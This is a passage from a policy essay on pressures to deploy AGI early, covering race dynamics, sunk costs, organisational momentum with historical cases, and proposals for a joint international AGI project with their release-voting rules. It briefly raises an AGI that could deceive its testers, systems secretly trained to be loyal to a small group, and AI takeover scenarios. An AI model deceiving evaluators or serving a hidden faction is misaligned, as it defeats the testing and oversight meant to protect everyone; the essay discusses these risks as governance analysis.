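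But the same belief can make a developer careful. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building AGI first. The person in Grace's example went ahead because they did not value humanity's future enough. A believer who values it highly should go ahead only if the risk seems low enough, so the safety of that decision depends heavily on how well they estimate the risk.

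### How a race can select for optimism

A sole developer that became one by winning a race may be unusually optimistic about the danger. Suppose five developers estimate a risk that is really 20 per cent, and their estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the five estimates will be 1.16 standard deviations below the true risk, so the most optimistic developer will put the risk at about 11 per cent (20 − 1.16 × 8).

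An optimist will probably spend less time on precautions, and may find it easier to raise money. If this helps the optimist to win, it will base its later decisions on its estimate of 11 per cent, even after the other four have given up. Suppose that releasing the system would do 100 units of good if it went well and 600 units of damage if it went badly. A developer that cared equally about everyone and believed the risk was 11 per cent would expect a net gain of 89 − 66 = 23, and would release it. At the true risk of 20 per cent, the release has an expected net loss of 120 − 80 = 40.

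This is closely related to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried developer sets the risk for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even when every agent wants only the common good. Suppose each of the five developers in the illustration would release the system only if it thought the risk was below 10 per cent. Each has about an 11 per cent chance of underestimating the risk that badly, and there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

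How much a monopoly reduces this risk depends on how the monopolist is chosen. If a government picked one of the five at random and closed the others, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 11 per cent. But the chance would still be 43 per cent if the most optimistic developer always won the race, because the winner would make the mistake whenever any of the five would have made it. A government that gave its licence to whichever company was ahead could have the same problem.

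The winner could correct for its own optimism. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have overpaid because everyone else valued the item less. A sensible bidder allows for this before bidding. A developer that knew the numbers in the illustration could likewise add nine percentage points to its estimate after winning. In practice, its leaders would have to admit that they might have won through overconfidence, when most winners prefer to attribute their success to skill.

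They might be right. The selection for optimism is also much weaker if skill and money help decide who wins. With a correlation of 0.5 between optimism and speed, the average winner would estimate the risk at about 15 per cent, which in this example is just high enough for it to hold the system back. Caution isn't always correct either. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their remedy, a principle that would have agents defer more to the group.

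The heads of the leading AI companies do not sound especially optimistic. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The questions differ slightly, but the answers suggest that races may select people who think AI is dangerous but trust themselves to handle it, as well as people who think it is safe. That would be just as much of a problem if that trust were misplaced.

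Selection can continue inside the company after the race is over. Suppose the employees' estimates of the risk also average 20 per cent, with the same spread, and everyone who puts it above 25 per cent resigns. About a quarter of the staff leave, and the average estimate among the rest falls to 16 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. If the company were the sole developer, these people would have no more careful competitor to join, so more of them might stay and argue.

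### Why past spending should not count

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. It should not affect whether to continue, because it is the same whatever happens next. If a company has spent $80 million on a project that needs another $30 million and will then be worth $20 million, continuing loses another $10 million and stopping loses nothing more. The same would be true if it had spent $8 million or $800 million.

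People often find it hard to think this way, especially about their own decisions. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because one has already put much into it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes the classic experiment, in which 240 business students each played a manager at a struggling company. About half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that someone else had chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had done badly and the other well, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

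The students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8 per cent of the new money (about $13 million) after bad results, but 46.0 per cent (about $9 million) after good ones. The effect was weaker when someone else had made the first choice, which suggests that students were partly trying to justify their own decisions.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) point out in *Escalation Bias* that Staw's students did not have enough information to know which division would earn more from the new money, so a sensible manager could have defended either choice. Staw therefore showed that people treated failure and success differently, but not that they made a mistake. Armstrong and his colleagues also ran seven comparisons with 365 students, using Staw's case materials but replacing research with advertising or product design. All these students had made the first choice themselves,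 so the bias should have been strong. On average they gave their chosen division 54 per cent of the money after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones.

Other attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported in *Economics and Business Review* (2021) that 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. But their experiment left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down the reasons for their first choice. Someone who has defended a decision in writing may find it harder to abandon. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks replications of the study, lists this failure alongside one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan the researchers registered in advance, found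 partial support for Staw.

The bias appears more clearly when people have something of their own to lose. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) reports an economic experiment in which subjects reacted differently to bad news if it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people earned a lottery by doing a task and could then swap it for one that was clearly better, but 23 per cent kept the worse one. The tendency to overvalue things one already owns explained only about a third of this.

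Escalation of commitment therefore seems to be real, but much less reliable than Staw's figures suggest. The founders of a sole developer would probably be prone to it, since they chose the project, worked on it for years and own a large part of it. But the people in these experiments were dealing with disappointing returns, not a product that might kill strangers. A dangerous AGI might also be a commercial success, in which case its developer would not think of it as a failing investment.

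### When finishing really is cheap

A developer that deploys a system after spending a fortune on it is not necessarily falling for the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose an AGI costs 95 to train and another 5 to deploy, brings benefits worth 90, and has an expected harm of 40. Before training, the project is worth 90 − 100 − 40 = −50, so nobody should start it. After training, deployment is worth 90 − 5 − 40 = 45, so a developer that ignored its past spending and counted all the harm would deploy the system.

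If tests then raised the expected harm to 100, deploying would be worth −15 and the company should stop. A manager who went ahead because of the 95 already spent would be making the mistake Staw was looking for. One way to check is to ask whether a newcomer given the finished system for free would release it. If so, past spending isn't the reason for deploying.

Deciding to train an AGI also makes deploying it more likely, because once the AGI is trained, the developer has already spent most of the money that might have deterred it from going ahead. The companies behind the Fermi 1 reactor put themselves in a similar position by building it before they had settled the safety questions.

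Handing the decision to someone new should reduce sunk-cost bias, and a test in a working organisation gave this some support. But people can also feel bound by what others have spent. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time and money into it. A new chief executive might likewise feel bound by the work of thousands of colleagues.

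### How "shall we?" becomes "when?"

Momentum comes from the ordinary way that large organisations get things done, and it can build even when nobody believes strongly in the project or wants to justify past spending. A company that plans to launch a system in June reserves computers for June, books staff, briefs officials and promises the product to partners. After that, the launch goes ahead by default, and anyone who wants to delay it has to upset other people's plans.

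A schedule also affects which doubts people can raise. An engineer who finds a fault that will take two weeks to repair can ask for the time and will often get it. But an engineer who says that nobody understands why the system behaves so well can't propose a repair or say how long one would take. A manager can't easily fit that into a plan, although it would be the most important doubt about a system like the one in Bostrom's story.

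When many teams share responsibility, serious risks can go unreported. Suppose ten teams each check one part of a system, and each finds a problem that adds half a percentage point to the risk of disaster. Everyone agrees that a delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least three points. Each problem is too small on its own for any team to ask for a delay. Together the problems add nearly five points, but no one is responsible for calculating the total.

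Career concerns can add to the pressure to deploy, because people admire persistence. In experiments reported in *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), observers saw decision makers who stuck to a course as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. An executive who cancels an AGI after promising it for years may lose people's trust, even if cancelling is right. Overconfident people also tend to escalate their commitment more when others can see their decision, but not when they decide in private. The decision to launch an AGI is very public.

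### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a project that outlived its original reason. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. The physicist Joseph Rotblat decided he no longer had a reason to stay, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

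In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) asked why the other scientists had stayed. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. These scientists thought the debate about its use should wait until after the test. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign against its further use once peace came. A few agreed the work should stop, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the rest were content to let other people decide.

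Almost all of these scientists had put off the question until it was too late to make a difference. The test took place on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, which left three weeks for debate. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that people there had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered. He also said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they build it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

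Some scientists did try to raise the question. Leo Szilard, whose warnings had helped start the American programme, wrote a petition that he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition is dated 17 July, the day after the test, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, with another chance to surrender before full use, and only 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective.

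Rotblat's departure did little to change anyone's mind, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Doubters could leave a secretive AGI developer in the same way, without their colleagues learning why.

But momentum was only part of the explanation. The United States was still at war with Japan and was preparing an invasion in which officials expected many soldiers to die. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Past spending also had some influence. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official who soon became secretary of state, warned President Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if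 the project failed.

The Manhattan Project is therefore poor evidence about how a developer with no enemies would behave. It is better evidence that a project may continue after the rival that prompted it is gone, because people inside can find new reasons to continue before anyone has to decide whether the original reason still applies. An AGI developer that began by racing China might similarly continue in order to advance medicine if China dropped out.

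### *Columbia* and a date without a competitor

NASA was not competing with an enemy when it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The Soviet Union's shuttle had flown only once, in 1988, and Russia was now NASA's partner in building the International Space Station. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in August 2003 that NASA had been under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule.

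The pressure came from NASA's promise to launch the final piece of the station's core by 19 February 2004. The station had gone far over budget, and the White House and Congress had lost confidence in NASA's management. NASA's leaders treated the date as a test of whether the agency could keep its word, and managers received a screen saver counting down to the deadline.

In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off another shuttle's fuel tank and damaged one of its booster rockets. Managers let flights continue before engineers had finished studying the problem. When *Columbia* took off in January, foam hit its left wing. Engineers asked for better pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The board concluded that the 2004 date had influenced many decisions before the flight and might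 have affected how managers dealt with the foam.

The date mattered even though *Columbia* was not going to the station, because a serious foam problem would have grounded later flights that were going there. Taking pictures would have required few resources, but a picture showing serious damage could have upset the entire schedule. An AGI developer with a launch date might avoid a test for the same reason, and would have a stronger reason to avoid a more revealing test.

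The loss of *Columbia* shows that schedule pressure can become dangerous without a competitor. But NASA's deadline mattered so much because politicians controlled its budget, so the pressure didn't come only from inside the agency. A sole developer that funded itself and had not promised anyone a deadline would be freer to wait.

### Why large organisations also stall and cancel

Large organisations also hold back products that they could release. Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but offered the public only limited trials, partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would harm its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Competition from ChatGPT brought about a release that the money already spent and the enthusiasm of Google's researchers had not. This strongly supports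 the view that rivalry causes haste, although Google also had another reason to hold back, since a chatbot might have damaged its profitable search business.

Governments sometimes abandon very expensive projects. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel had been dug. The estimated total cost had risen to about $11 billion, so roughly $9 billion was still unspent. Congress could save most of the cost by stopping, but a developer that had already trained its AGI could not.

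The Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island is a closer comparison, because its owner was a monopoly and had finished building it. The Long Island Lighting Company, the local electricity supplier, planned the station in the 1960s at a cost of about $70 million. It kept going through years of delays and growing public opposition until the cost reached about $6 billion. But local officials decided people could not escape safely in an accident and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. In 1989 the company agreed with the state to close the station, which never supplied power commercially. The managers could have stopped at any point but didn't, and it took outsiders with power over the project to keep the reactor from being used.

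These cases suggest that an organisation is more likely to cancel a project before it has spent most of the money, and more likely to leave a finished product unused if releasing it would threaten an already profitable business. Outsiders can also stop a release if the insiders need their cooperation. Release is more likely when the product is finished, its managers have promised a date, and the danger is uncertain enough for them to explain away. A sole developer with a newly trained AGI could be in either position. It might be earning plenty from its older models and have no reason to hurry, or it might have spent years promising cures by a particular date.

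Momentum can also favour delay, because it tends to preserve the current plan. An organisation that plans to launch in June unless someone objects will launch if nobody speaks up. If its plan is instead to keep testing until someone makes the case for release, the same silence leads to more tests, and perhaps to the endless postponement that worries Bostrom.

Developers are least likely to delay internal deployment. It doesn't require a launch, customers or cooperation from outsiders, and the new system would be the best tool available to the people who had just built it. They might begin using it in their research on the day training ended, without anyone having decided that this was safe. A waiting period such as Anthropic's 14 days would at least prohibit internal use before a set date.

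## Proposals for a single joint AGI project

Supporters of a joint project owned and governed by several states hope that doing the most dangerous work in one place would end the race and leave time for safety. Their plans differ over who may join, who must stop building, who pays, what the project is for and who decides when to release a system. Those choices affect which deployment pressures would remain once the rivals were gone.

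### The atomic plan of 1946

The idea of a single joint project is older than AI. In January 1946 the American government appointed a committee to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's proposals appeared in the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

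*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself instead of only policing the states that did it. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the production plants, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States could do other research and run safer power reactors, under licence and with inspections.

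Allowing only the Authority to run uranium plants would make cheating easier to prove. An inspector who found a country running one would not have to judge what the country meant to do with the uranium, because running the plant would itself be a violation.

Plans for a joint AGI project usually replace control of uranium with a limit on computing power. But the atomic plan could leave some useful work, such as generating electricity, to individual countries. With AGI, the dangerous training run also produces the system people want to use, so a joint project would have much more to gain from releasing what it built.

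The Authority was also supposed to strengthen security and promote the beneficial use of atomic energy. The American Atomic Energy Commission later had similar duties and struggled to reconcile them. Nobody found out whether the Authority would have done better, because the Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946.

### A world laboratory and a ban on everyone else

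Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the closest equivalent for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China might lead it, other countries could join, and its member states would jointly support it. It might be based somewhere neutral, such as Singapore.

Members would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) describes this as around the size of ChatGPT, so the ban would cover even models far less capable than today's best. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Members would also lower the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing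 power.

MAGIC would aim to build AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. It would first try to make provably safe systems that were as capable as existing ones, and only then slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. This would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, whereas NASA's managers asked the *Challenger* engineers to prove that the seals would fail.

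The plan is much vaguer about who would judge the proof. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would decide on release. Miotti would let MAGIC build powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence that this was safe, but does not say how many leaders would have to agree or what would happen if they and the researchers disagreed.

This gap matters because the members would have good reasons to be impatient. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's general-purpose systems to automate a large fraction of today's work and create enormous economic value. The members would share that value, which the paper counts as an incentive to join. Every member would then be waiting for its share, including any government that had closed its own AI industry in return for one.

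MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as curing cancer or extending life, which might relieve some of this pressure. Suppose AGI would prevent a million deaths a year, but these narrow systems could prevent 600,000 of them. A year's delay in releasing AGI would then lead to 400,000 deaths instead of a million. The case for hurrying would be weaker, though members would still be waiting for the economic gains.

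MAGIC's secrecy could make bad decisions harder to stop. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, risk prison for revealing secrets, and be unable to take similar jobs after leaving. These rules would help prevent theft, but someone who thought a release was too dangerous would have few people to tell. Joseph Rotblat was in that position when he left Los Alamos. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

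### The comparison with CERN

Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory where states share the cost of particle accelerators. Others use the phrase for a shared laboratory without MAGIC's ban on competitors.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that such a laboratory would not by itself close any company or stop any country from running its own project. He doubts that the kind of laboratory governments would agree to today could take a commanding lead. Although it would have no shareholders, it would be another competitor in the race, and perhaps a slow one. He also expects that a laboratory with staff from around the world would find it very hard to prevent espionage.

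Public funding creates its own pressure to deploy. The managers of an AI laboratory would know that governments could cancel it, as the American Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, and they might want an impressive system to show before the next budget. Unlike publishing a result early at CERN, releasing an untested AGI to secure funding could do great harm.

### An American-led partnership of allies

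The comparison with CERN is also weak because particle physics has little military use. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) therefore prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost. He proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and private companies to build frontier AI, up to and including AGI.

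The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries. China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage, and Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. He would not ban private projects, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so other developers could no longer compete at the frontier.

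Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions after informing or consulting its partners. The partners could object or leave, but would have no formal vote. The partnership would either sell access to its models itself or send the models to licensed companies to adapt and sell.

He ranks this plan above private and national projects on safety because it would have several decision makers and a clear lead. He argues that companies must satisfy shareholders, may run out of cash, and don't have to take into account the harm they do to others. A purely national project might rush to gain an advantage over other countries. The ranking is his own judgement, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

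Belfield's argument about safety relies heavily on the project's lead over China, which would still be a rival. The partnership would also bring in some of the companies' commercial pressures. Belfield thinks that companies would join willingly only if they could profit. He adds that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American share index, and that no American government would want to cause a crash by preventing them from earning money from AI. This would give a president a good reason to let them profit, and also a reason to approve the next release.

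The partnership would begin with a pilot project, and the partners would pay for larger computers only if each stage succeeded. Belfield expects them to decide whether to fund the next stage every year or two. Funding the project in stages limits how much they can lose if it goes badly, but managers would repeatedly have to show success by a fixed date. NASA's managers had a similar reason to keep the shuttle flights scheduled after *Columbia*'s on time. The partners could reduce this pressure by counting a well-justified delay as a success.

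### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He would create an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, named after the one that built the first global network of communications satellites. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

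The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. Other countries could join later. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approved it and could check that the model would not contribute much to automating AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would receive access to some of the project's models and a share of the profits, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

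Members would fund the project by buying shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes. MacAskill would also require two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this second requirement.

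MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, so that it could slow down as AI began to improve itself rapidly. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Such pauses are a more modest aim than MAGIC's open-ended wait for proof, and would be easier to achieve in a project with impatient members.

A related proposal might reduce the members' impatience. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises an argument for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, while promoting useful ones such as forecasting. If this is technically possible, which its author doubts, businesses could keep earning money from useful systems while the project held back dangerous ones. The project would then resemble a monopolist that could wait because its older models still sold well.

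### Buying time with larger training runs

To get decisively ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill grants that this would speed up AI development. He would gladly accept an earlier AGI if its developers had more control over it, including the ability to stop and start.

Belfield's projections can be used to estimate roughly how much time this could gain. He thinks the largest training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, which he dates to 2022. At that rate, the computing power used in the largest training run would grow about 3.2 times a year. A rival that kept to the trend would need almost a year to match a training run three times larger than its own, and two years to match one ten times larger.

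But the project would also reach AGI sooner. Suppose a training run ten times larger produced AGI in 2030 instead of 2032. If the project then paused for its full two-year lead, it would release the system in 2032, when a rival would have built one anyway. Researchers would have two years to study a finished AGI before its release. That would be very useful if safety work goes fastest once researchers have the real system, as Bostrom assumes in his model of the best launch date, but less useful if the system could deceive its testers. If the members refused to pause, the project would only bring the danger forward.

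The larger training runs would also make it more expensive to pause. MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger might cost $10 trillion. If the members borrowed this at 5 per cent, they would pay $500 billion a year in interest, or about $42 billion for each month the finished system earned nothing. If the run were only three times larger and cost $3 trillion, the interest would be $12.5 billion a month. The project could sell older models during a pause, but its members would still know how much each month of delay cost them.

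MacAskill suggests selling shares in stages to finance successive training runs. The project would therefore have to keep attracting investors, and a long pause would make its shares harder to sell. It might have to choose between raising enough money to stay ahead and using its lead to pause.

### What the first Intelsat was for

The original Intelsat shows that states can build something commercially valuable together. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States founded it in 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its members funded it, paid for the service they used and received returns on their investment.

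But the United States wanted a quick victory in the space race, and Intelsat succeeded by deploying the technology fast. A failed satellite would have wasted money and damaged prestige without threatening everyone on Earth. Intelsat is good evidence that governments can pool money and agree on a programme, but little evidence that they would leave a finished and profitable system unused.

Intelsat's history also suggests that an AGI monopoly might not last. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, though it remained small. Intelsat kept most of the international market for more than a decade, but then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and governments privatised it in 2001. MacAskill's plan requires the AGI monopoly to last only through the most dangerous period, so a similar decline would ruin the plan only if it came early.

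### Why states might join

MacAskill puts political feasibility first among his aims. Under his plan, the United States would benefit by sharing the cost with other countries, securing its supply of chips and keeping most of the control. Its allies would gain some influence over a technology that might otherwise leave them powerless. They could also pressure the United States, for instance by refusing to supply the machines that make advanced chips.

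MacAskill describes two views of AI that might lead American leaders to join a single joint project. They might think AI is about as important as electricity, and join mainly to share the cost. Or they might expect AI to start improving itself so fast that it transforms the world within a few years, and join because they fear the result. He thinks the second view would make them more likely to join, but that they are more likely to hold the first.

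Leaders' reasons for joining the project would affect how long they would tolerate a delay in deployment. Those who joined to save money would want a return on their investment, while those who joined out of fear would be more willing to accept a delay, though some might fear other countries more than the AI itself.

In the autumn of 2026, American policy, including the White House accord and President Trump's speeches, pointed away from any joint project. Trump's wish to stay ahead fits MacAskill's plan better than MAGIC, which would require the United States to give up its lead. But a president who thought his country was winning alone would have little reason to give eight allies a say over release.

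### Bostrom's alternative of open investment

Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to achieve some of the same aims without an intergovernmental project. One or more private companies would build AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether there should be one company or several.

If there were to be only one AGI company, its home government could help it by restricting rivals' access to chips and letting it buy its competitors. Foreign countries could each own up to perhaps 20 per cent of the company. The home government could still forbid an unsafe release or halt development, but would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom thinks this would be quicker to arrange than a treaty, because it relies on existing property law and doesn't need massive public funding.

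He also argues that it would share ownership more fairly than a national project. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates that world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so the advantage is modest.

The profit motive would remain, and Bostrom assumes it would strongly influence the company. He wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they have a personal reason to protect the company from seizure. But the same leaders might have to decide whether to block a release, and blocking it would make them poorer. A rule against officials owning shares would remove that conflict but also some of the protection he wants.

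Wide ownership could also make the company more careful. A pension fund that owned shares in the AGI company and in thousands of others would lose far more from a global disaster than it could gain from an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that the company's shareholders might care about much more than its profits. The effect would depend on whether those shareholders had enough votes. In his illustration, founders might hold shares with 1,000 votes each, while the shares open to everyone carried only one.

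### Which pressures would remain

None of these plans would remove every pressure to deploy early. The version of open investment in the table has a single company.

| Plan | Pressures it removes | Pressures it keeps | Pressures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Rivalry between members; private investors' demand for profit | Governments' wish for growth, cures and military power; rivals in countries that stay out | Members waiting for a promised share of the benefits |
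| CERN for AI, without a ban | Private investors' demand for profit | Rivalry with companies and other states; researchers' wish to see the system work | The need to impress governments before the next budget |
| American-led partnership | Rivalry between Western developers, once it has absorbed them | Rivalry with China; American government demand; companies' demand for profit | A test of success before each round of funding |
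| Intelsat for AGI | Rivalry between members and with countries that accept the limit | Demand for profit; government demand; rivals that reject the limit | Returns expected on far larger investments |
| Open global investment | Rivalry within the home country | Demand for profit; home government demand; foreign rivals | Officials and politicians who own shares |

MAGIC would remove the most rivalry, but only if its ban worked in nearly every country that could build advanced AI. The two American-led plans require less international cooperation but leave more of the rivalry in place. They also give the most influence to the United States, whose armed forces have already shown how much they want AI.

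Joint ownership would help only somewhat with harm to people outside the project. The nine founding countries in the Intelsat for AGI proposal have about 9 per cent of the world's population, compared with 4 per cent for the United States alone. A project led by the United States and China would represent about a fifth, but most victims of a global disaster would still be outside it.

The nine founders might still be too ready to deploy, because they would take about two thirds of the profits from Intelsat for AGI while their citizens made up only about 9 per cent of the people at risk. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because other countries would also benefit from cheap access and new medicines. MacAskill could improve the balance by raising the 10 per cent he sets aside for those countries, but the founders would then have less reason to fund the project.

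### The danger of concentrating power

A joint project has to do more than reduce the pressure to deploy. Davidson and Hadshar think merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain, and that anyone very confident that a merger would be good is mistaken.

Critics of a merged project argue that it would control more resources than any one company does now. It would also have no competitors with the expertise to notice and expose its misconduct, and the American government would work with the project more closely than it could with several companies. A small group might use such a project to seize power permanently, for example by secretly training its systems to be loyal to the group.

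Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that the safety benefits would be large. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American project's work. If the United States had merged its projects to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. Without a merger, regulation could restrain the race between Western companies, and some of them might compete to look safer than the rest.

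Their conclusion depends on that regulation working. The failures of 2026 and the new models that followed suggest that several competing companies can be hard to restrain, though governments have barely tried. Among the joint plans, the objection is strongest against Belfield's partnership, where the American government would decide almost alone. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each member would fear the others and demand safeguards.

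Those safeguards would have to keep working after the project succeeded. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring its own rules once it had become enormously powerful. Forethought suggests that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. This is partly why MacAskill wants his treaty to be temporary, with a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

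MacAskill shares some of these doubts. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries that such an unusual form of government might make poor decisions, be slowed by bureaucracy or concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Bureaucracy might usefully delay a release, but Forethought also lists incompetence as a possible cause of an AI takeover. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, and thinks the work is worthwhile mainly because a sudden change in politics might leave governments very little time to design a project.

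One remedy for concentrated power would make it harder for a joint project to delay releasing new models. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, giving the rest of the world access to advanced AI. The licensed companies in Belfield's proposal would do much the same. But these companies and their customers would want the project's next model as soon as possible.

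## Whether a joint project's rules would hold back release

A joint project's response to impatient governments, companies and customers would depend first on its release rule, which sets out who must agree before the project deploys a system. Most proposals leave this rule vague, but MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI gives enough numbers to work out who could approve or block a release.

### Who could pass a release

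In MacAskill's proposed project, votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52 per cent, the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent, and states in good standing (those that respect the limit on training) hold 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale. A release needs two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires the support of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty does not.

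If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine could pass a release with a third of a point to spare. No release could pass without the United States, because everyone else has only 48 points in total. Blocking a release that the United States wanted would take more than 33.3 points. The states in good standing and the buyers of the 23 points would together have 33, so they would need a founder to join them.

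Companies may buy some of the 23 points but cannot vote. Forethought's draft treaty doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total, and this could determine who controls the project.

| What happens to the 23 points | American share of the vote | Further points the United States needs | Points needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States buy them all | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 | More than 33.3 |
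| Companies buy them all, and they still count | 52% | 14.7 of the other 25 | More than 10.3 |
| Companies buy half, and that half drops out | 58.8% | 7 of the other 36.5 | More than 29.5 |
| Companies buy them all, and they drop out | 67.5% | None | Nobody could block it |

In the last row, the United States has 52 of the 77 points that count, just over two thirds, so under the draft treaty it could release any model alone. It would keep that power only while companies held at least 22 of the other 23 points, and would lose it once other states had bought more than one. But the project would sell these 23 points in stages. If unsold points also didn't count, the United States would start with 67.5 per cent of the vote, enough to release a model alone.

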